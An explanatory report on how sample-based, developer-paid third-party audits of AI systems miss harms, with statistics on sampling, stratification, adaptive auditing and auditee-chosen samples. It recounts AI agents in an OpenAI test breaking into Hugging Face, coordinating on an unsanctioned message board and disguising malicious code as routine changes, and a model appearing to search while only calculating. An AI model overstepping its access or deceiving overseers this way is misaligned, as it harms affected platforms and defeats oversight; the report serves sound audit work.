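# Reliability of sample-based and developer-paid third-party audits of AI systems

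## What an AI audit examines and how it can miss a harm

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside organisation judges the system, or the company that built it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Customers, insurers, investors and governments want these conclusions because many of the relevant facts about an advanced AI system are confidential, and few outsiders could interpret them anyway. The conclusions are useful only if auditors tend to find and report harms in the system's behaviour. That is in doubt because the auditor often examines cases that somebody else selected in advance, and the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor.

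That company is the auditee. There may also be a supervising authority, which sets rules for auditors and can discipline them. In American financial auditing, this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The public means everyone who relies on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

### Audits and evaluations

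An audit compares behaviour with an expectation, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) define it in *Outsider Oversight*. They classify audits by who conducts them: a company auditing its own product (first party), a customer or its agent checking a supplier (second party), or an ostensibly independent body (third party). An evaluation is only a measurement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it.

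A tester who asks a chatbot for nerve-agent instructions in fifty different ways and counts how often it complies is running an evaluation. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when someone compares the count with a limit that the company has promised or the law imposes, checks that customers use the same version of the chatbot, and signs a conclusion that others can rely on. In practice, people use the two words loosely. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen places these activities on two scales, one from open-ended exploration to a single precise test and the other from low to high independence. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires independent audits of one bias metric, is at the precise end. It lets people compare companies, but Bogen considers it a poor way to discover new kinds of discrimination.

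Independence is also a matter of degree. In a developer-paid audit, the company being audited pays the auditor. Credit ratings have the same arrangement, called "issuer-pays", in which the seller of a bond pays for its rating. Raji and colleagues point out that some people would call a hired consultant's work a third-party audit, while others would say it isn't external oversight at all because of who pays. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, presents third-party assessment as a way to confirm or complement a company's internal work "where appropriate". An auditor hired to confirm a company's claims starts with the issues the company considers important.

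### How an engagement runs

An audit begins with a contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as confidential and negotiated separately for each audit, so outsiders seldom learn what the auditor was allowed to examine or publish. The parties agree on the scope (which systems, risks and dates), then the auditor's access, then the cases to examine. The auditor reviews those cases, drafts findings, takes comments from the auditee and publishes some version of the result. The auditee takes part in most of these steps.

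In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate. The investigation had no pass mark, so it was not strictly an audit, but it followed the same steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail.

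OpenAI chose the dates the review covered. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. They left out others, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request data and often received it. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

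METR first worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. This was a preselected sample, meaning a set of cases fixed before the auditor starts work, usually by the auditee or by a rule the auditee knows. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the unsanctioned message board on which the attack was organised. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its enlarged set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. METR could make this check because it had a copy of the board, which did not depend on anyone's choice of transcripts.

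Reviewing the material was harder than getting it. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one episode, an attacker had disguised malicious code as a routine change, and the agent summarising it did not say explicitly that this was deceptive.

At the end, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that, when making judgement calls about the text, it had been aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in again.

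METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses similar pressures in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its release. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Few auditors are this open about their terms. METR's openness is a reason to trust its account, and it makes the influence easier to see here than in engagements whose terms stay secret.

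### Three places to lose a harm

A miss is a harm that exists in the system's behaviour but does not appear in the auditor's report. It can happen at three stages. The harm may lie outside the material the auditor examines (coverage). It may lie in that material without the auditor seeing it as a harm (recognition). Or the auditor may see it and leave it out of the report (reporting). Multiplying the rates of success gives the overall chance:

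*chance that the report contains the harm = coverage × recognition × reporting*

A hypothetical audit has coverage of 0.5, recognition of 0.7 and reporting of 0.8. Of 100 harms, 50 fall within the material, the auditor recognises 35 of those, and 28 reach the report. The audit therefore misses 72% of the harms, although none of the three rates looks disastrous alone. A perfectly honest auditor would still report only 35, whereas perfect coverage, with the other two rates unchanged, would raise the number reported to 56.

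Multiplying the three rates gives the exact share of harms caught if recognition means the share of covered harms that the auditor recognises, and reporting means the share of recognised harms that the auditor reports. If the rates come from different sources, such as a recognition rate from an experiment with planted flaws and a coverage rate from a count of products, multiplying them assumes that covered harms are about as easy to recognise as the rest. Suppose instead that half the harms are blatant and occur in the main product, with coverage and recognition both at 0.9, while the other half are subtle and occur in obscure products, with coverage of 0.1 and recognition of 0.5. Average coverage and recognition are still 0.5 and 0.7, but the audit now catches 34% of the harms, nearly all of them blatant. If the subtle harms are the well-covered ones, the figure drops to 22%. The simple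 product also counts every harm equally, whatever its severity.

An AI audit can miss a harm if it covers only part of a system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model alone and only 3% to the full system, which includes the software, tools and filters around the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from accurate findings about a part. For example, a company may run a well-controlled public chatbot alongside an internal version with wider permissions. An auditor who sees only the public chatbot can describe it accurately and still mislead readers about the company's AI as a whole.

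A missed harm cannot always be assigned to a single stage of an audit. Raji and colleagues recount that the American standards institute NIST tested face-recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and so overlooked that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. One could call this a failure of coverage, because the comparison was not on the list of tests, or a failure of recognition, because nobody looked for the pattern in the errors. Either way, the remedy is to compare results across demographic groups.

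### Why a bigger audit may not help

Audits miss some harms by chance. If one conversation in 100 contains a certain harm, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain no example of it about 37% of the time, whereas a random sample of 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. Auditors can make this kind of miss rare by taking a large enough sample, and statisticians have formulas for the size needed.

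Other misses are systematic, meaning that the audit would miss the same harm however often it was repeated. The usual cause is the sampling frame, the full list of cases that the sample comes from. If the harm occurs only in a product that is not on the list, a sample of any size will miss it. In the Hugging Face investigation, rereading the first 285 transcripts could not have revealed an agent whose transcript OpenAI's search had missed, but a different rule for selecting transcripts helped. Recognition and reporting can also fail systematically, when the auditor has no category for a type of harm or when a contract lets the auditee remove a whole class of findings. Enlarging an audit with a systematic gap can mislead readers, who will take the larger number of cases as a reason for confidence.

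A clean report is therefore weaker evidence than an adverse one. A single verified example proves that a harm exists, but an audit may find no example either because the system is safe or because the audit missed the harm at one of the three stages. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain harm exists, and an audit would report it 28% of the time if it does and raise a false alarm 2% of the time if it does not. An adverse report would raise the probability that the harm exists to 93%, while a clean report would lower it only to 42%. If the audit caught 95% of such harms, a clean report would lower the probability to about 5%, so clean reports are more informative when audits miss less. Audits can also underestimate severity because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

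Companies often fix problems before publication, so an audit report may be clean because the company has already removed the harms the auditor found, and those harms should not count as misses.

### Access, time and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues surveyed AI assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send a system inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer can. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal workings. They seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months. They also had a fraction of the developers' computing power and staff. Some found that the model had changed halfway through the test, or that the provider had swapped in a weaker version without notice. Assessments tended to cover a few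 areas of risk and to examine single uses of a system more than extended ones.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, and they relied on their own experience where published sources were lacking. They know the obstacles at first hand but also have an interest in wider access. METR's two engagements in 2026 went deeper than the norm the paper describes. One used raw model reasoning from four companies, and the other used about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. The survey is therefore already somewhat out of date on the deepest assessments.

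The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can judge how far to rely on an audit. Its cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled probing; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
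| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the system's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled systems; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any area | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
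| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers near the state of the art and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 within months, while levels 3 and 4 still needed research. The scale is verbal and gives no detection rates, so it provides no figures for coverage or recognition. Its higher levels mainly widen coverage and make concealment harder. The scale does not ban payment by the auditee until level 3, and an auditor at level 2 must still assume that the areas sampled are representative of the rest.

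## How many cases an auditor must examine, and which ones

An auditor who examines a sample of ordinary size from a system's behaviour will usually miss a rare harm. This is true even in the simplest case, where the auditor draws the sample from complete records, without interference from the auditee, and recognises every harm in it.

### Random samples

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a certain harm, which makes 1,000 harms a day. Write *p* for the rate of harm and *n* for the number of conversations the auditor draws at random. Each draw misses the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so if the draws are independent,

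*chance of seeing no harm = (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing no examples is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, which is 30,000 conversations in this example. At two minutes each, one person would need 1,000 hours to read them, and a reader who overlooked some of the harms would have to read proportionately more conversations.

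| Rate of harm | Harms a day in 10 million conversations | Chance that 1,000 random conversations contain none | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | under 0.01% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.9% | 3 million |

The size of the service hardly affects these numbers. A sample of 30,000 is 0.3% of the day's conversations, and it would work just as well for a service ten times as busy, although that service would produce 10,000 harms a day. The percentage of conversations an auditor reviewed is therefore a poor guide to whether the audit would find the harm. A 1% sample of 100,000 conversations is 1,000, which would probably include no harmful ones, while 1% of 10 million is 100,000, which would almost certainly include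 some.

Solving the same equation for *p* gives the "rule of three". After *n* random cases without a harm, the auditor can rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The auditor who read 1,000 clean conversations can rule out rates above 3 in 1,000. That limit is thirty times the true rate and would mean 30,000 harms a day. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the auditor would have found a harm at least 95% of the time. It does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what else the auditor knows about the system.

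Measuring how often a harm occurs takes far more cases than detecting it. If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 30,000 will contain three examples on average. If the auditor finds exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000. To measure the rate to within about 20%, the auditor needs about 100 examples, which would take about a million conversations. Searching for several harms also requires a larger sample. With ten unrelated harms, each occurring in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 30,000 has only a 60% chance of containing at least one example of every harm. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 53,000 conversations.

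*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for a real search. After the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers searched about 700,000 randomly sampled ChatGPT replies for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their automated search would notice any type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types. On these assumptions, they could rule out only harms common enough to appear about 20 times in the sample on average, instead of three, which is a rate of about 1 in 35,000. In the example above, a harm just below that rate would still occur nearly 290 times a day.

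OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency its sampling could be expected to measure for types of misbehaviour the company already tracks. A random sample of 1 million conversations would include a failure that occurs once in 10 million only about 10% of the time, even though the chatbot in the example would produce that failure every day.

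Violation rates near 1 in 10,000 are realistic. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled, automated graders judged that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies, disallowed help with non-violent wrongdoing in 11, and disallowed content about self-harm in about 4. An auditor would need about 2,700 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the sexual content, 26,000 for the help with wrongdoing, and 81,000 for the self-harm content.

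### Clustered cases

The formula holds if the auditor picks each conversation separately from the whole log, even if the harms are spread unevenly. Conversations from the same user tend to resemble each other, so the formula fails if the auditor picks users and reads several conversations from each.

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 users at random and reads ten conversations from each, again 30,000 in all. In the extreme case, the harm occurs in every conversation of 1 user in 10,000 and nowhere else. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000 if all users are equally active, but reading ten conversations from one user reveals no more than reading one. The chance of missing the harm therefore rises from 5% to 74%, the same as with 3,000 independent conversations. In a milder case, where 1 user in 1,000 is affected and the harm occurs in a tenth of that user's conversations, the chance of missing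 it is 14%.

Survey statisticians summarise this loss in the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of cases from each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the cases within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. In the extreme case ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10 and the 30,000 conversations have an effective sample size of 3,000. In the milder case ρ is about 0.1, and the effective sample size is roughly 16,000. The formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of detection.

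Cases can also cluster by topic. If an auditor writes 1,000 test prompts as fifty variants each of twenty scenarios, and the harm depends on the scenario, the test may be little more informative than one with twenty cases. Cases taken from a single week of logs are clustered in time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions during that period may explain part of the variation. An auditor who receives logs from only one week could overestimate how well the system behaves if misbehaviour was unusually rare that week.

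Drawing each conversation separately from a long period makes the cases independent. Taking one conversation per user does too, but it under-represents heavy users, so their conversations need extra weight in any estimate.

### Stratified samples and reweighting

An auditor who knows where harms tend to occur can find them by examining far fewer cases. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose an automatic filter flags 2% of the chatbot's conversations, and these contain 80% of the harms. The 200,000 flagged conversations then contain 800 harms, or 1 in 250. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm, the auditor needs about 750 random conversations from this stratum, compared with about 30,000 without the filter.

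The other 9.8 million conversations contain the remaining 200 harms, or 1 in 49,000. An auditor would have to read about 147,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one of those harms. An auditor who reads only the 750 flagged conversations examines none of this unflagged traffic, which is 98% of the total. This matters most if the unflagged harms differ in kind from the flagged ones. For example, a filter that responds to violent language may miss dangerous medical advice given politely. How much reading the filter saves also depends on its quality. If the flagged 2% contained only 20% of the harms, 750 flagged conversations would have just a 53% chance of including one.

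Now suppose the auditor reads 1,500 conversations from each stratum and finds six harms among the flagged ones and none among the rest. Simply dividing six by 3,000 gives 20 harms per 10,000 conversations, twenty times the true rate, because half the sample is flagged but only 2% of the traffic is. To correct this, the auditor reweights the results, multiplying the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of the traffic:

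*0.02 × 0.4% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.008%, or 0.8 per 10,000*

Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 133 in the day's traffic, and each unflagged one represents about 6,500. The estimate is close to the true rate of 1 per 10,000, but it is very uncertain, almost entirely because of the unflagged stratum. By the rule of three, finding no harms in 1,500 unflagged conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 500 in that stratum, or 19,600 harms a day. Finding one harm there would have raised the estimated daily total by about 6,500.

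To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, an auditor can follow the statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule and sample each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the variability of its cases. In a sample of 30,000 conversations, about 6,700 would come from the flagged stratum, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 93,000 conversations drawn without strata. To apply the rule, the auditor needs a rough idea of the rate in each stratum beforehand.

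Reweighting works only if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. A purely risk-directed sample, in which the auditor examines only cases that look dangerous, breaks the second condition, because unflagged conversations have no chance of selection and no weight on the flagged ones can make up for that. Six harms in 1,500 flagged conversations is a sound finding about flagged traffic, but the daily total could still be 800 harms or many thousands. Picking cases by hunch breaks the first condition too, because the chances of selection are unknown.

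OpenAI's own safety tests provide evidence that prompts chosen for their difficulty can be a poor guide to whether a new model will misbehave more or less often in real use. Its Challenging Prompts set consists of real user prompts that had previously led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this set with a random sample of real conversations, in which they removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. Across three successive model releases, the real-world rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 instances. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven, about as many as expected by chance. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, disallowed answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per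 100,000 replies in real use.

Predictions based on the random sample also had weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. One behaviour, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, occurred 35 times per 100,000 replies, compared with a prediction of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the live product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

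An outside auditor rarely has access to a developer's logs. The researchers' estimates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when they used recent ChatGPT traffic, and by a factor of 2.4 when they used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. The public data is still accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, at least for a chatbot similar to the one that produced it.

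### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Few auditors can examine tens of thousands of cases for each harm, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from fewer tests. Their methods make up for the missing observations with assumptions or deeper access to the model.

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare harm occurs by making it more common in the sample and then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each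 harmful answer, the original's probability of a harmful answer is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original.

These probabilities concern repeated answers to one request, a source of risk that many tests do not cover. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only its most likely answer to each, it complied with 1.6%. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. However, harmless changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the whole range of requests that users make. An auditor also needs a copy of the model with adjustable internals, which black-box access does not provide.

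A second approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a small test set, including requests that would almost always get a safe answer. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a curve for how the highest values rise with the number of requests, then extended it to a much larger number. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000. For requests about making dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the single riskiest request were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. A curve fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which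 requests are in the test set.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that approaches rare behaviour in steps. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour, generates variants that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeats the selection. If each of four rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, those that remain represent 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. The method needs only ordinary access to the model and as few as 200 tests. The researchers applied it to ten openly available models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

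Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long answers and, in the open models, repetitive ones. Both come in degrees, so each round can select for more of the behaviour. This would not work for a harm that is either fully present or absent. The prompts are also artificial, assembled from another model's vocabulary by a mathematical rule, and Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An auditor could use the results to compare two models under the same conditions. But an auditor with ordinary customer access who wants to know how many of a day's conversations contain a harm still has no easier alternative to a large random sample.

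### Letting earlier results guide the next choice

In adaptive auditing, the auditor uses the results so far to decide what to examine next and when to stop. Many testers already do this when they try a range of cases, notice a weakness and concentrate on it. But conventional significance tests assume that the auditor fixed the sample in advance. An auditor who recalculates the result after every case, and stops as soon as it looks significant, will eventually wrongly report a failure in a sound system.

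Anytime-valid tests solve this problem because their error rate stays controlled no matter when the auditor stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the claim that an AI system meets a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The test works like a series of bets. Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor starts with one unit of money. Before each case, the auditor picks a group and bets that the system's accuracy there is only 60%, at odds that would be fair if the accuracy were 85%. An error multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, about 2.7, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, about 0.7.

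If the system meets the standard in every group, the auditor cannot expect to profit, whichever groups they examine next. The chance that the money will ever reach 20 units is then at most 5%. An auditor who declares a failure at 20 units will therefore wrongly fail such a system at most 5% of the time, regardless of how earlier results influenced the choice of cases. With these odds, five errors in the first ten cases are enough to reach 20 units.

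To pass a system, the auditor must make a second series of bets, this time against the claim that their strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has examined that many cases. An auditor can therefore stop early after finding a failure but must finish the planned search before passing a system.

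The researchers first tested the method on 448 science questions, with simulated answers that were worse in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could detect it by examining 15 to 25 cases. An adaptive auditor who did not know found it more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, who frequently passed the flawed system. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

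Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists, and no auditor can confirm this from a few dozen cases. An adaptive sample also does not give an average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately seeks out difficult cases. The small samples are enough only to find frequent failures. Even if all the chatbot's harms fell in a known group making up 5% of its traffic, 1 in 500 conversations in that group would contain one, and the auditor would need to examine about 1,500 conversations from the group for a 95% chance of seeing a harm.

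An adaptive auditor can estimate an average by adding a model of how the system behaves. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, did this for fairness audits with a method called BAFA. BAFA estimates the gap between two social groups in how well a system ranks cases, for example in how often it scores a toxic comment above a harmless one. It trains small stand-in models to reproduce the system's answers so far. Among the stand-ins that fit those answers, it looks for the two with the largest and smallest gaps, which give a range for the true gap. It then queries the system on the cases where these two stand-ins disagree most, which narrows the range.

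The researchers compared BAFA with stratified sampling on two systems. The table gives the average number of queries each method needed to bring the error in the estimated gap below a chosen limit.

| System audited | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier with deliberately planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier with deliberately planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
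| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, 41-fold, came from the classifier, whose planted gap was about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini is closer to what an auditor would meet in practice. Its gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.05 would be useless, and the fivefold saving at the stricter limit is the relevant one. BAFA was less accurate than ordinary sampling on GPT-4.1-mini during the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the stand-in was a much smaller and different kind of model. For the same reason, BAFA's range contained the true gap less often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the classifier, where the rate was above 95%.

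BAFA saves queries, but the auditor still needs correct labels and group membership for the pool of cases, about 50,000 in each experiment. If human labelling is the main expense, the saving is much smaller than it appears from the table. Repeatedly training the stand-ins also takes considerable computing power.

Adaptive selection can also fill gaps in existing records. A company that wants to replace an AI agent often has logs from the old one, and the new agent may behave in ways that the logs barely cover. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose a method, CAD, that adds a limited number of new trials, called probes, to such logs. It estimates how often the new agent would enter each situation and take each action there, and compares this with how often the logs and probes together contain that combination. Its measure of mismatch is the sum, over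 all combinations, of

*(share in the new agent's behaviour)² / (share in the data)*

If a combination makes up 20% of the new agent's behaviour but 1% of the data, it adds 0.2²/0.01, or 4, to the sum. If it also made up 20% of the data, it would add 0.2. CAD chooses probes that reduce the sum and repeats the calculation as results arrive. It then reweights all the data to match the new agent's expected behaviour, much as an auditor reweights strata.

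Li and colleagues first tried this in a small simulated maze, using logs from an agent that seldom reached the far side. The new agent's true score was about 3. With 100 logged runs, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was also about 3, so the logs alone were almost useless. Adding five probes that acted at random barely helped, while five runs of the new agent itself cut the error to about 0.9 and five probes designed by CAD cut it to 0.3. CAD's advantage shrank as the number of probes grew, and at 200 it was about as accurate as plain runs of the new agent.

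Another experiment used a driving system in a simulator that replays real traffic recorded by Waymo. With 1,000 logged drives and 50 probes, the typical error in the estimated safety penalty was 0.038 from logs alone, 0.023 after adding runs of the new system, and 0.011 with CAD. Doubling the logs to 2,000 drives hardly changed the logs-only error because the additional drives covered the same situations. In one of the seven settings, with 500 logged drives and 100 probes, simply running the new system did slightly better than CAD, but the difference could be due to chance.

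CAD estimates average performance, and its designers leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. To use CAD, the auditor must know the probabilities with which the new agent chooses its actions and be able to run probes safely. Those conditions are easier to meet for an agent in a driving simulator than for one that works with live accounts and documents.

### Keeping part of the budget random

When each case takes hours to examine, an auditor can afford only a few dozen. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, consider such a case. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, and the three researchers propose that auditors regularly ask staff to explain, without AI assistance, a piece of research for which they are responsible. Staff who cannot do so fail the audit, and releases that depend on the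 work stop until they can. The paper gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

These figures come from the same formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which assumes random selection and independent failures. Bodkin and colleagues regard 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget that would expose a widespread loss of understanding. It would do little to expose a limited one, since even 17 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 16%. Failures are also probably not independent, because members of one team share habits and deadlines. If the 17 audits covered only five teams, and each team understood either all of its work or none of it,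 the chance of detecting a 25% failure rate would fall from 99% to 76%.

The proposal gives auditors wide discretion to choose work that is important or new, or that shows signs of little human review. Bodkin and colleagues think early detection depends on such cues when failures are rare. But they also want auditors to select part of the sample at random, either overall or within each unit of the organisation, so that results are comparable over time. If auditors chose every case by its apparent risk, the failure rate in the sample could rise just because they had become better at spotting weak work. Auditors may drop a case they chose themselves if a first look suggests low risk, but they must complete every audit assigned at random.

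Random selection also checks the risk cues, because it can find harms in conversations the cues did not flag. An auditor of the chatbot with time for 3,750 conversations could read 750 flagged ones and 3,000 chosen at random from the rest. The flagged sample would have a 95% chance of containing a harm. The random sample would have only a 6% chance of containing one of the 200 unflagged harms, but if it contained none, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that the unflagged traffic contained no more than 9,800 harms a day. Reading 3,750 flagged conversations instead would almost certainly reveal a harm, but the auditor could not set any limit on the number of harms in the other 98% of the traffic.

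## What happens when the audited company chooses the sample

The calculations so far assume that the auditor draws cases from complete records. In many audits, however, the company supplies the cases, and the auditor must rely on the company's account of how it chose them. Such a sample can omit most of the harms even if nobody meant to hide any. A company that wants to hide harms can manipulate the sample to leave out even more, and a supervising authority's statistical checks will catch only some of these attempts.

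### Gaps that arise in good faith

Companies have ordinary reasons for giving auditors only part of their data. A privacy team may remove conversations about health. An engineer may export logs from one region, or from one version of the product, because they are stored in a single database. A vendor may send the test set it already uses for its own quality checks because it is readily available. Any of these choices can leave a large share of the harms out of the sample, and usually nobody has measured how large.

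Suppose the company behind the chatbot in the earlier example withholds the 2% of conversations that its filter flags and gives the auditor access to the rest, which contain only 200 of the day's 1,000 harms. A random sample of 1,000 conversations now has about a 2% chance of including at least one harm, down from about 10%. For a sample of 30,000, the chance falls from 95% to 46%. The auditor's arithmetic would be correct for the conversations the company provided, but not for the full day's traffic.

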